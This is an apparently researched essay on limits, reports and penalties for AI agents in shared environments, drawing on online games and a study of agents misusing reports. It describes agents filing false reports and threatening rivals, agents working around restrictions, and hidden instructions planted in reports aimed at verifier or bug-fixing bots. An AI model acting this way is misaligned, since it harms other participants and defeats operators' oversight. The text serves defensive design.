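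An operator can also restrict actions to particular places. In the simulated towns, agents could vote only at the town hall and file complaints only at the police station. Akkil and colleagues had the software check these conditions and block the action if one failed, whatever the agent argued. But the towns' bans on theft and arson existed only in text, and agents in some towns broke them hundreds of times.

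Such a check protects only the tools that have it. Agents in the towns could also write new tools, which became available to everyone once the residents approved them. Any tool that agents write needs the same checks as the operator's tools, or agents can use it to bypass those checks.

Finally, what an account may do can depend on its standing. Many months after leaving Ultima Online, Koster realised that players might have policed it successfully if the punishment had been losing the ability to kill. Similarly, an agent that keeps deleting other people's work in a shared folder could lose the ability to delete and still do the rest of its job.

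### Ultima Online's killers

Rich Vogel, a senior producer on Ultima Online, recalls in PC Gamer's *Pioneering MMO designer details the hard lessons learned about griefing, skinning pets* that the game launched with "no boundaries". One player killed an eight-year-old girl's pet, skinned it and handed her the meat.

From the start, computer-run guards executed criminals in the towns, but outside them players had to police one another. Gangs waited at busy spots and ambushed anyone who travelled without a crowd. Some players formed militias to fight the gangs, but there were too few militias, and Koster explains in *So Let's Get Practical* (1998) that they could not keep track of who had done what. The developers therefore had the server keep track. Their first system, notoriety, measured different kinds of conduct on one scale, so it identified killers poorly. They replaced it with a system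 that marked characters as murderers only for killing.

Under the new system, every character began with a blue name. Attacking, robbing or looting an innocent turned the name grey for a short time, and anyone could attack a grey character. Murder victims could report their killers, and after five reported murders in a short period, the killer's name turned red. Red characters could not use shops or the bank, guards attacked them on sight, and whoever killed one received a bounty.

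The system had several loopholes. Murders dropped off the record after eight hours of play, so a patient player could kill somebody every day and stay blue. Killers learned to step into another player's area spell on purpose. When the spell injured them, the server marked its caster as a criminal, and they could then kill the caster legally. The server also marked people as criminals when they had done nothing wrong. Sanderson once hit a companion by accident and turned grey, and a stranger killed and looted him for it.

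Some players enjoyed being outlaws. The guard stations displayed lists of the most wanted characters, and *The Rise of POMG, Part 4*, a history of the game, quotes Koster calling these lists "a high-score table for player killers". The developers then made murderers lose some of their abilities when they died, but according to the history, killers took this as a further challenge. The developers also added a murder count that fell much more slowly and a permanent tally of how often a character had turned from blue to red. Characters that turned red too many times stayed red for good.

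All these measures discouraged killing without making it impossible, and beginners suffered most from it. Sanderson played for three weeks while writing his article, and strangers attacked him about once a day and killed him three times. As a professional game designer writing about the problem, he had a reason to keep playing, but a newcomer who had just bought the game could quit.

### A consensual world and an open one

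The April 2000 patch kept the existing world as Felucca and added Trammel, where players could attack one another only if they belonged to the same guild or their guilds were at war. Both copies had similar geography, and a character could access the same bank box from either.

Trammel's designers also dealt with attacks that needed no weapon. They stopped players from stealing from each other, and stopped characters from blocking each other's way unless they were at war. Objects on the ground no longer blocked anyone either. Under these rules, the players who stood in the doorway in *The Division* would not have blocked anyone.

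The designers had to block some helpful acts too. Outsiders had been healing one side in guild wars, and the other side could not attack them because they were not part of the war. In Trammel, players at war could therefore receive healing only from their own guild, which meant that a passing stranger who only wanted to help could not heal a dying player who was at war.

Even then, the developers had missed things. The day after the patch, they stopped flying creatures from blocking people's way in Trammel and players from dispelling one another's magical gates there. Within two weeks, they had also barred pets from looting corpses.

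The main evidence for the split is how many players stayed. Gordon Walton, the executive producer responsible for Trammel, later wrote that killing had driven away more than 70% of new players. MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online* adds that they left within 60 days. According to Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015), Trammel doubled the number of players, and the extra newcomers who stayed far outnumbered the killers who left. About 5% of the people who had already quit tried the new version, and very few of them stayed.

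Trammel may not have caused all of the growth. In GameBanshee's *Ultima Online Retrospective*, Kirk Black, who worked on the game from 1998 to 2001, says he helped it grow from 96,000 subscribers to 240,000 in markets such as Japan and China. Some of the new subscribers may have joined because the game had become available in their country.

Players' choice of where to live is better evidence. The Escapist reported in a 2006 interview with Koster that most of them had moved to Trammel. Both worlds were available at the same time under the same subscription. Trammel had a whole map of empty land, so some players may have moved to build a house, but it's hard to believe that most would have left a world they preferred.

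Koster had opposed a switch of this kind, and he told The Escapist that it traded players' self-determination for security. He thought the murder counts and loss of abilities had been making steady progress, and that the natural next step was to let players run cities and control fighting in their own territory.

He has since conceded much of the argument. He writes in *UO postmortem from GDC2018* that open killing was unquestionably a business mistake and that the population roughly doubled after the split. In *The neverending griefing discussion*, he describes the years of gradually tightening rules as a "slow-drip torture" that drove away many hundreds of thousands of players. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim of steady progress.

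But he still regrets that designers gave up on letting players govern themselves. He argues that once administrators had all the power, they had to do all the policing, and on the largest services they eventually stopped bothering. He prefers the approach of Reddit and Discord, which divide their services into small areas and give users a lot of control over each one. The link from Trammel to badly moderated social networks is speculative, since those networks had plenty of other reasons to neglect moderation. His narrower point, that somebody else has to act against offenders if victims can't, is sound and resembles Sanderson's worry about consent flags.

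Walton and Koster now agree that the split was good for business. They cannot settle whether player-run cities would have done better, because nobody tried them in Ultima Online. Walton also admits that killers who lost their easy victims did not enjoy hunting each other, and that the world felt less intense and real to everyone. That can badly hurt a game, but hardly anyone will miss the danger in a folder of contracts, so an operator of agents at work should usually choose limits like Trammel's.

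### When a penalty becomes a price

EVE Online gives each star system a security rating. In the safest systems, computer-run police destroy the ship of anyone who attacks another player without legal grounds, but they arrive only after the shooting has started. In the least secure systems, no police come. The police punish attacks without preventing them, and some attackers treat the loss of their ships as a business expense.

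Here is a hypothetical attack with invented figures. Several pilots attack a freighter that carries cargo worth 400 million. They are certain to lose their own ships, which are worth 100 million in total. Half the cargo survives the explosion, and a friend who did not fire a shot collects it. Their expected gain is:

**0.5 × 400 million − 100 million = 100 million**

The police have caught every attacker, but the attack is still profitable. The penalty acts as a price, which the attackers will pay whenever the cargo is worth more than 200 million. None of it goes to the freighter's owner. The attackers gained 100 million, while the attack destroyed 300 million worth of ships and cargo, not counting the freighter.

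If the operator raises the penalty to 250 million, the attackers lose 50 million on this attack, but they can wait for a cargo worth more than 500 million. The owner can also split the cargo into four loads of 100 million. At the original penalty, attacking each load would bring in 50 million and cost 100 million. Neither measure will stop a griefer who would gladly give up 100 million to ruin someone's evening, so the operator has to make the attack impossible to prevent that.

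A price on attacks may deter agents better than people if the agents only want the gain. But it has to exceed the gain from the most profitable attack, not just a typical one. A human pirate might watch one trade route for an evening and attack whatever looks promising, while a deployer with 200 agents can inspect ships on every route, day and night, and attack only the one whose cargo is worth more than the price.

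### Police drones and lawless space

SpaceMolt applies the same design to AI agents. Every star system has a police level from 0 to 100, which generally falls with distance from an empire's capital. SpaceMolt's *Police, Bounties & Crime* gives the delays in turns of about ten seconds each, and the table converts them to seconds.

| Police level | Drones respond after | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No delay | Empire capitals |
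| 60–99 | 10–20 seconds | Core systems |
| 20–59 | 30–40 seconds | Outer and border systems |
| 1–19 | 50 seconds, with weak drones | Edge of the frontier |
| 0 | Never | Lawless space |

According to SpaceMolt's *Game Features*, an older guide, about 430 of roughly 500 systems are lawless. Players docked at a station cannot be attacked, so a threatened agent can escape if it reaches one in time.

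At most five drones pursue each criminal, and they do not follow one who flees to another location, even in the same system. The attacker still owes a bounty, which the game deducts automatically at the next visit to one of that empire's stations. Payment clears the criminal record and restores some of the lost reputation, so for an attacker with money the bounty is almost a fee for attacking. An attacker who can't pay spends 24 hours in detention, unable to travel, mine or fight, and still owes the money afterwards.

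Detention would bore a person but not an agent, and the agent's deployer can use another account in the meantime. The deployer can also divide the crime between accounts. One account destroys the victim's ship and incurs the bounty, and another, which has attacked nobody, collects the cargo, since anyone at the scene may take what is in a wreck. Thieves in Ultima Online used a similar method outside banks. When the guards executed the thief, a partner took the stolen item from the body.

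SpaceMolt exempts declared wars from policing. Ultima Online has a similar exemption, but only if the other guild declares war in return. SpaceMolt's guide mentions no such condition, though ending a war requires one side to propose it and the other to accept. Creating a faction is free, so a griefer could apparently found one, declare war on a small mining faction the same day and legally attack its members, even in a capital. If that works, the exemption should require the victim's consent or at least a few days' notice.

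Players can found their own stations only in lawless space, where they are responsible for defence. Ironlight Crossroads, the station that AetherWraith wrecked, was one of these stations. Its owners, Ironlight Combine, committed 196.6 million credits over the next 23 hours, and SpaceMolt reports that the station was back online after about 22 hours.

The figure of 196.6 million credits measures spending on the response rather than the damage from the attack. The largest item was 90 million for licences to build four types of warship, which did not produce any ships. Another 68.1 million went on facilities and upgrades, about 45 million of it explicitly for defence. Ironlight ordered ten large station guns that will need coolant for as long as they exist. SpaceMolt's developers were delighted, because one player's attack had set miners, haulers and manufacturers to work. In an environment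 meant for useful work, the same spending would be a heavy cost of leaving people to protect themselves.

Some effects also spread beyond lawless space. The price other buyers paid for aluminium ore more than doubled, and the price of titanium also rose. But across 126 actively traded goods, the prices they paid were generally flat or lower, so most bystanders probably noticed little. An operator that confines attacks to one area should still check what that area shares with the rest, such as a market or a message board.

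### Uses that nobody planned

Habitat, the early graphical world from Lucasfilm Games, had to work over slow modems. Its users could talk in word balloons, send messages and use a limited set of props. Postrel notes in *Learning from Habitat* that it still quickly became complex. Two of its creators, Morningstar and Farmer (1990), drew on that experience in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* to warn later designers against trying to plan a world in detail, because users will always find uses for it that no planner foresaw.

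When Ultima Online opened, Farmer said its makers had ignored much of what the industry had learned in ten years. Their spells and wanted lists support his criticism, but experienced designers had the same trouble. In Simutronics' DragonRealms, dead characters lost more skill the longer they waited for someone to revive them. Clerics could cast a spell to prevent the loss, and everyone expected them to do so before reviving anyone. Some clerics deliberately skipped the spell to hurt the people they revived. The staff took the spell away from several offenders and later changed the code. The offenders resented this because the game had allowed what they did.

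An operator who cannot foresee every abuse might find it simpler to set hardly any limits and let people adapt. The Minecraft server 2b2t has done roughly that since December 2010. Players may use cheating software and destroy anything they find, and the map has never been reset. More than a million people have explored it.

Most of what has survived there is far from where people arrive. Newcomers appear in a wasteland that others have stripped of food and filled with lava and traps, and starvation is the most common cause of death. Experienced players build their homes far away and keep the locations secret. They have also built long roads out of the wasteland and formed lasting groups. Players have learned not to trust anyone, and there is a detailed history of who betrayed whom.

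2b2t shows that a world can last for years with almost no rules, but it is weak evidence that others would. Its players joined knowing what it was like, and similar servers that emptied out after a month are much harder to find. Its operators have also intervened. They patch exploits that break the game, and they introduced a queue when a popular video brought thousands of people at once. Since December 2025 they have also banned hateful content.

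Secrecy protected players' bases until 2018, when a group found a flaw that let them view distant parts of the map. The server limited how many requests they could make, but this led one of them to make the search more efficient by writing a program that predicted where people were heading and looked only there. By the time the operators fixed the flaw in July 2021, the group had found 15,000 bases, and an allied group had looted many of them.

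### Limits for agents that can try everything

Tedium does much to protect people in a virtual world. Most players will not test every door in a city or search millions of map squares for a hidden house. An agent can do both overnight and share what it finds with a hundred others. Limits that depend on nobody bothering to look, such as unlisted pages or a warehouse in a remote system, therefore protect poorly against agents.

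Limits that depend on chance fail in a similar way. According to SpaceMolt's older guide, the drones in an empire's home system had a 50% chance of intercepting an attack. If each attempt succeeds half the time and failure carries no penalty, an attacker has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts will probably let at least one through in 100. The operator can penalize each failure, for example with a growing delay for all of the deployer's accounts.

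For irreversible or very damaging acts, the safest limit is a list of what an agent may do, with everything else blocked. If the operator instead blocks harmful acts one at a time, a deployer like the Kurarin fleet's will move on to the next gap. An agent can also look for gaps in a list of permitted acts, but it will find fewer, and the operator can read the whole list beforehand. The disadvantage is that the list also stops people and agents from doing good things the operator didn't foresee. SpaceMolt's rescue factions might never have appeared if the developers had permitted only the missions they had planned.

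It makes sense to set strict limits on harm that the operator can't undo and looser limits elsewhere. In a shared folder, agents could write freely in their own drafts, face a longer delay after each mistake in common documents, and have no way to erase the history.

When the software refuses an action, it should tell the agent which actions are allowed instead. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a bare error message as an obstacle to work around, as OpenAI's agents on DseWiki worked around their restrictions. If the software offers to save a refused edit as a suggestion, an honest agent can easily continue.

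Operators can also use the agents' persistence to test the limits before opening an environment. They can run a copy of it and reward agents for reporting each way they find around the limits. Each tester should have several accounts and permission to work with the others, because a single agent might never discover that one account can do the killing while another collects the cargo.

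## Taking reports without letting them become a weapon

Operators depend on reports because the people and agents in a shared environment see far more of it than staff do, and they know which acts hurt. Software can stop an account from deleting a paragraph, but it can't detect that a polite new paragraph is a lie about a competitor, who will probably notice within the hour.

Someone also has to read the reports. In the DeepMind experiment, the whistleblowers' complaints went to a channel that nobody checked until the run was over. But an operator that acts on every report will also act on false ones, which are complaints against people who broke no rule. Some false reports are mistakes, but griefers can also file them deliberately to get their victims banned.

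### Bans before a battle

In Amazon's online fantasy game New World, groups of players called companies fight scheduled wars over territory. Few players can take part in each war, so each side knows which opponents it would like to keep out. PC Gamer's *Are New World players getting each other banned to win wars?* collected complaints from players who said rivals had mass-reported their best fighters just before a war, and that the fighters had received 24-hour bans. One player wrote that 50 of the 100 people in their company were banned. Someone else, in a post that later disappeared, described discovering the method and using it on another company's strongest members.

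Amazon replied that it never banned anyone automatically and that its staff reviewed every report by hand. Its forum moderators had given mixed messages, and some seemed to say that a certain number of reports triggered a ban. Most of the evidence comes from angry players, so it is hard to know how often false reports got someone banned. But if Amazon's account is right and the players were innocent, human review did not protect them, because the reviewers believed the false reports.

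World of Warcraft players described something similar in *Players Abusing Mass Report/Auto Suspension System in WSG*, a forum discussion about a capture-the-flag contest. They accused a rival group of reporting opponents for offensive names to get them suspended during a match, and counted three cases. One reply joked that this was a modern solution for a team of strangers facing an organised group.

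A 24-hour ban can keep a player out of a war until it ends, and a successful appeal the next day doesn't give the territory back. The operator should therefore look at when a report arrives and what the reporter stands to gain. If the report is about an offensive name, the operator can wait until the match is over and change the name rather than ban the player.

Counting reports is even riskier when the participants are agents. If 20 complaints triggered a suspension in SpaceMolt, Brocktree could get anyone in the game suspended with a tenth of his swarm. An operator that counts reports at all should count only one per deployer.

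### Yahoo Answers

Yahoo Answers, a site where anyone could post a question for others to answer, opened in December 2005. By the summer of 2007, trolls and spammers were flooding it. Most of the abuse came from a small number of people, according to O'Reilly's *Case Study*, but the staff could not keep up.

Randy Farmer, one of Habitat's creators, worked on the solution and described it in Habitat Chronicles' *Randy Interviewed on Community Management* (2008). Under the old system, a report waited in a queue until an employee looked at the post and removed it, typically more than 12 hours later. Trolls wanted to irritate people on the home page, where new questions appeared. By the time an employee reviewed a troll's question, it had long since moved off that page and the troll had already irritated people there.

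The new system let users hide a post immediately. It compared the reporters' past accuracy with the author's reputation. Trolls usually had no reputation, so a few reliable reporters could hide a troll's post. The site then told the author how to appeal, and employees reviewed only the appeals. *Trust based moderation* (Zaltzman and Le, 2017), a Yahoo patent, describes combining the trust placed in each person who has reported the same item.

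Small Business SEM's *Yahoo Answers Expands Community Moderation* explains that Yahoo did not tell users when they had become trusted reporters. This made it harder to sell a trusted account or bully its owner, although any user could have got a rough idea of their status by reporting a post and seeing whether it disappeared.

Farmer says the site used to take 12 hours to hide 95% of the posts it eventually suspended, and that the new system cut this to less than 30 seconds. Reports later fell significantly, which he attributes to the trolls giving up. That is plausible, since hardly anyone was seeing their posts. But a post hidden within 30 seconds also has fewer readers who could report it, so reports would probably have fallen even if the trolls had kept posting.

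Farmer doesn't say how many innocent posts the system hid. A mass false report against a well-regarded user would have been difficult, because reporters needed a good record and lying would have damaged it. Honest newcomers had less protection, since they had no more reputation than a troll. If the system got it wrong, they only had a post hidden and had to appeal, whereas a New World player could miss the war.

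Speed matters even more in a forum for agents, because a hundred of them may read a post within a minute of its appearing. If it contains malicious instructions, some may act on them immediately.

### Agents that report their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents would misuse reports as players do. They built three simulated environments in which agents compete for up to 15 rounds:

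- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product on social media. In every round, 64 simulated users can vote for their favourite post, and an agent earns a point per vote. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and ban deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot environment, 16 to 64 agents meet in pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users pick the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
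- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The fish breed, but if fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The rules come from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

Agents could report one another, giving a reason in writing. An agent that the system removed earned nothing from then on.

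Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. They made other bad agents with one of three sets of written instructions. One told the agent to win at all costs, another also hinted at abusing reports, and the most explicit told it to use reports as a weapon. The good agents were either trained on good advice and secure code or instructed to be friendly.

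At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher proportion of false reports than the good ones, though their training never mentioned reports and their instructions told them to follow the rules. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors. In rare cases, they also tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened rivals. As a result, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

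The chatbot agents rarely thought of reporting anyone in early trials, so the researchers reminded all of them to consider how to improve their standing and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Pairing these questions may have suggested that reporting an opponent could improve their standing. But the good agents got the same reminder, and it didn't affect them the same way.

In the fishing environment, by contrast, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting served these agents' own interests. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most from removing whoever is emptying the lake. An operator could make false reports less tempting by reducing what the reporter gains from a removal. For instance, New World's operator could let a company replace a banned fighter.

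When told only to win, the agents with written instructions filed slightly more false reports than good agents in the marketing and chatbot environments, and they matched the fine-tuned agents only after being given a hint. In the fishing environment, the same instruction led to so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. A deployer who tells an agent to win at all costs could therefore cause many false reports without having thought about reports at all.

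A report counted as false if another model, GPT-5 mini, judged that the target had not broken a rule. GPT-5 mini agreed with a stronger judge on 81–89% of the agents and tended to miss violations, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. These errors make the exact rates uncertain, but they would not easily explain why bad agents openly planned to eliminate their rivals.

### Five ways to handle a report

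Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes anyone who receives a report.
- **Checked** first sends the report to a verifier, a small language model that reads the rules, the reporter's reason and what the target did in the last three rounds. It removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round.
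- **Backfire** does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each reporter a reliability score based on past reports. The scores of everyone who reports the same agent add up, and the verifier looks at the case only when the total reaches a threshold. The result then changes the reporters' scores, and the total goes back to zero.
- **EscRepVote** adds harsher penalties to RepVote. A false report costs more reliability than a valid one earns, and every further false report costs more than the one before.

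A good mechanism removes many violators and few compliant agents. The researchers combined both measures into one score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 3 means roughly that, averaged over the run, the share of violators removed was three times the share of compliant agents removed. The table shows each mechanism's score, with the best in each row in bold.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
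|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
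| Chatbot | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

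The naive approach did worse than chance in five of the twelve settings. Adding the verifier helped in all but one of them, even though the verifier was a tiny model. The researchers chose a small one because checking every report with a large model would cost too much.

Backfire performed best in five settings, including all three where the bad agents were told to abuse reports. Those agents lied so often that their reports exposed them. But Backfire scored only 0.72 against the fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, the worst result in the table. Good agents sometimes report someone by mistake, and the verifier sometimes rejects a correct report. Backfire removes the reporter in both cases, so it keeps removing good agents even when few agents lie.

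It might do even worse with people, who would soon learn that they can lose their account over a failed complaint. A victim who wasn't sure of the rules would then have good reason not to report. The simulation is weak evidence about this, because the agents saw a list of who had been removed but never learned whether the verifier had accepted their own reports.

EscRepVote won only four settings, but it came first or second in eleven, and its lowest score was 1.77. An agent that files a false report loses influence but stays until someone else files a valid report against it. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings, although it used 71% more in the setting that took the most verifier time. For an operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect, it looks like the safest choice of the five.

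### Working out a reporter's reliability

EscRepVote calculates reliability from the number of valid reports, *v*, and the number of false ones, *f*:

**reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))**

The number *k*, which is 3 in this example, sets how heavily the formula penalizes false reports. The 2 and the 3 in the formula give a newcomer a reliability of 2/3, or about 0.67.

A reporter with 8 valid reports and 1 false one scores (2 + 8) ÷ (3 + 8 + 3 × 1) = 10/14, or 0.71. A reporter with 4 valid and 4 false reports scores (2 + 4) ÷ (3 + 4 + 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)) = 6/37, or 0.16. RepVote, which adds the unweighted number of false reports to the denominator, would give the second reporter 6/11, or 0.55.

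The verifier looks at a case when the total weight of the reports reaches 2/3. The first reporter can therefore trigger a check alone. Reports with the second reporter's weight of 0.16 trigger a check only when there are five of them, since four add up to 0.64. The five could come from five equally unreliable reporters, or from one who reports the same rival in five different rounds.

RepVote's milder penalties allow what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. An agent can file one valid report for every two false ones and keep a reliability of about 1/3 forever, so two such agents are enough to trigger a check. Counting every false report three times lowers that reliability, but it still levels off. Under EscRepVote, each additional false report takes more valid ones to offset. A newcomer who files one false report needs 6 valid ones to get back to a reliability of 2/3. After two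 false reports it needs 18, and after three it needs 36.

### What could go wrong in a real environment

The growing penalty also lowers the scores of honest reporters who file enough reports. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time. After 100 reports it scores 0.68, just above the threshold. Its score falls to 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000, hardly better than the reporter who was wrong half the time. The simulations were too short for this to matter much, but an agent that watches a busy forum could file 1,000 reports in a week. An operator could avoid the problem by counting only the last 100 reports.

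New accounts are another weakness. Each one starts exactly at the threshold, so a deployer with 100 new accounts can trigger 100 checks on one target before the system has evidence that any of them lie. If the verifier convicts an innocent agent once in 50 checks, and its mistakes are independent, the target has an 87% chance of being convicted at least once. Ye and Steinhardt didn't let new agents join during a run, and they list changing populations as future work. The operator could give newcomers less weight, but griefers often pick on newcomers. Where the operator can link a deployer's accounts, it would be better to have them share one reliability score.

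The verifier reads the reporter's reason, so a lying reporter could also attack it by hiding instructions there, and a violator could do the same in an advertisement. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test this. One defence might be to have the verifier judge the target's actions before it reads the reason, and to send any disagreement to a person.

The simulated agents were also simpler than real ones. Half of them were bad, a far higher share than most places would tolerate, and each stayed good or bad for the whole run. A real deployer might file honest reports for months and then lie once, just before an important contest. The formula would give that lie nearly full weight. It therefore works best against agents that lie repeatedly, and it would have done little to stop a carefully timed report in New World.

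### Reports about bugs

A false report about faulty software wastes someone's time even when it accuses nobody. In 2019, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws. By early July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were low-quality AI-generated text and only about 5% described real flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on the lead developer's blog. The volunteers received about two submissions a week, so they got a genuine report roughly once every ten weeks. Bad reports written by people had also increased, according to the post.

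An operator can make such reports less profitable. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes a project that stopped paying for reports for this reason. But careful researchers lose the money too, and someone still has to read the growing number of good reports. In early tests, one Anthropic model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code.

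SpaceMolt gets most of its bug reports from AI agents or the people who run them. cahaseler (2026), one of the game's developers, writes in *Behind the Scenes* that the agents' reports are often hallucinated or based on a misunderstanding. Others are excellent, because some agents find bugs fascinating and try to reproduce them systematically. cahaseler also runs two players himself and passes their bug reports straight to the AI that writes the code. AetherWraith wrecked the station of one of these players, Ironlight Combine.

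A Claude instance called Patch answers players on the game's forum, and cahaseler reads each of its posts before it goes up. He supervises the instances that write code less closely because tests can catch their mistakes, while only a human reader will catch a mistake in a forum post. If Patch confirmed a bug that did not exist, other agents would believe the official account and act on it.

Handling reports used to mean copying discussions from Discord, a chat service, into Claude by hand. A bot now does most of this work. SpaceMolt explains that the bot reads Discord, sorts the reports, checks with the developers, writes a fix and tests it. A person then decides whether to release the fix.

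The developers say the "scariest question" about the bot is whether a player will exploit it. A player could hide instructions in a bug report, or describe a rival's fair advantage as a bug. For example, the Kurarin fleet's deployer could have reported that the patch ending the fleet's free ship modules was a bug. The bot might have believed the report and written well-written code to restore the exploit.

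The main protection is that the bot cannot release its own changes. A player who fools it must also fool someone who knows how the game is supposed to work. The developers have since added rules in response to the bot's mistakes and cut it to a third of its former size, but they still don't let it release anything.

According to SpaceMolt's *Behind the Scenes*, when cahaseler makes changes with Claude, a second instance reads the whole change and rates its risk as low, medium or high. It looks for problems such as effects on the economy, lists its concerns, and waits for him to review them. The second instance may notice a side effect that the first missed, but a misleading report could fool both if they both read it.

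Human approval is also weaker than it sounds. The team released 798 versions in 86 days, and nobody read most of the changes. One of those changes took the whole server down by switching a single value from true to false. The person approving a change can judge whether the game needs it, but may not know much about what else it does. Making the bot reproduce each bug on a test copy of the game before it writes a fix would help. A made-up bug would usually fail that test, even if the report was convincing. A complaint about a rule that works as intended would pass, so a person would still need to reject it.

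## Judging cases and choosing penalties

A report is only an accusation, so someone has to decide whether it is true. Game companies have mostly used their own staff, juries of players, or classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones. An AI model that can read the rules and the evidence is a fourth option.

Staff know the rules and can act immediately. But Blackburn and Kwak (2014) point out in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* that staff review does not scale to tens of millions of players. Staff also make mistakes. Amazon's employees reviewed every New World report by hand and apparently still believed some false ones.

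### A jury of players

League of Legends is a game in which two teams of five, mostly strangers, try to destroy each other's base. Its developer, Riot Games, opened a court called the Tribunal in May 2011. A case began only after other players had reported someone hundreds of times over dozens of matches. The software chose at most five of those matches at random and showed jurors the chat, the scores and the reporters' comments, with the names removed. Jurors could vote to punish or pardon the player, or skip the case, and the majority decided.

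It is often hard to tell whether a player who keeps dying is helping the enemy on purpose or is just bad at the game. Teammates who have just lost are poor judges of this. Jurors were better placed because they had not lost the matches themselves and could look for a pattern across several of them.

Riot also wanted jurors to decide what counted as bad behaviour. A Tribunal designer told Kou and Nardi (*Governance in League of Legends*, 2014) that the company used the verdicts to learn what players considered appropriate. The written rules were vague, such as "Show Humility in Victory". This let jurors use common sense, but one player complained that people could report each other for nearly anything.

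Jurors could judge up to 20 cases a day and could not discuss them with each other. At first, Riot paid them a little game currency for each vote that matched the majority, worth about two US cents by Blackburn and Kwak's estimate. A juror who expected most defendants to lose could earn it by voting to punish without reading the cases. *New Tribunal Features* (Moobeat, 2012) reprints Riot's announcement that jurors who came for the currency tended to be the least accurate. Riot stopped the payments that autumn and instead showed jurors their results and a ranking. The ranking gave bonus points for streaks of "correct" votes. If "correct" meant agreeing with the majority, jurors still had a reason to guess how others would vote.

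It is unclear how good the verdicts were. Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, said in 2013 that the Tribunal agreed with the company's own staff about 80% of the time, and that the staff were harsher. MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015) reports that he later put the agreement at 98%.

The court also needed an enormous amount of reading. Players cast 105 million votes by March 2013. Blackburn and Kwak estimate that a case took about 190 votes, but dividing the total by the 1.46 million cases they collected gives only about 72. Either way, dozens of people read the same five chat logs to settle one case. An offender might wait two weeks to a month after the offence for an explanation, according to Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?*

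Riot took the Tribunal down in early 2014. Kotaku Australia reports three reasons that Lin gave a year later: it was too slow, it worked only in English, and jurors who saw nothing but bad behaviour became biased towards punishing. There is good evidence that it was slow. The claim about English is harder to accept, because Blackburn and Kwak had collected more than 220,000 cases from the Korean Tribunal. So is the claim about bias, because Lin had earlier described the jurors as more lenient than his staff.

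### Teaching a program to predict the jury

Blackburn and Kwak trained a classifier on their 1.46 million cases. They turned each case into 534 measurements, such as how often the accused died, how many teammates complained and how pleasant the chat's words were. When the classifier compared a player the jury had punished with one the jury had pardoned, it rated the punished player more likely to be guilty about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was better at identifying players the jury had overwhelmingly pardoned (88%) than those the jury had overwhelmingly punished (75%).

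The two researchers suggest that the classifier could replace the jury with little loss of accuracy, since the jury agreed with Riot's staff only 80% of the time. But the classifier's 80% measures its agreement with the jury, so it could add its own mistakes to the jury's. Their more cautious proposal, to let the classifier settle the clearest cases and have people judge the rest, is easier to defend.

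The number of teammates who had reported the accused was one of the strongest signs of guilt. Relying on that number is reasonable if people report honestly, but a group could exploit it by filing false reports. An operator that trains a classifier on past verdicts should check whether adding reports changes the classifier's output.

### Overwatch and VACnet

Valve, the developer of the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, used a stricter jury, mainly to catch cheats. In its system, called Overwatch, experienced players watched eight rounds of a match, which took about ten minutes. The replay called the accused only "The Suspect" and left out the chat, according to Rock Paper Shotgun. For each of four charges, the jurors chose between "Insufficient Evidence" and "Evident beyond a reasonable doubt". The Escapist reports that Valve dismissed the case unless they all agreed.

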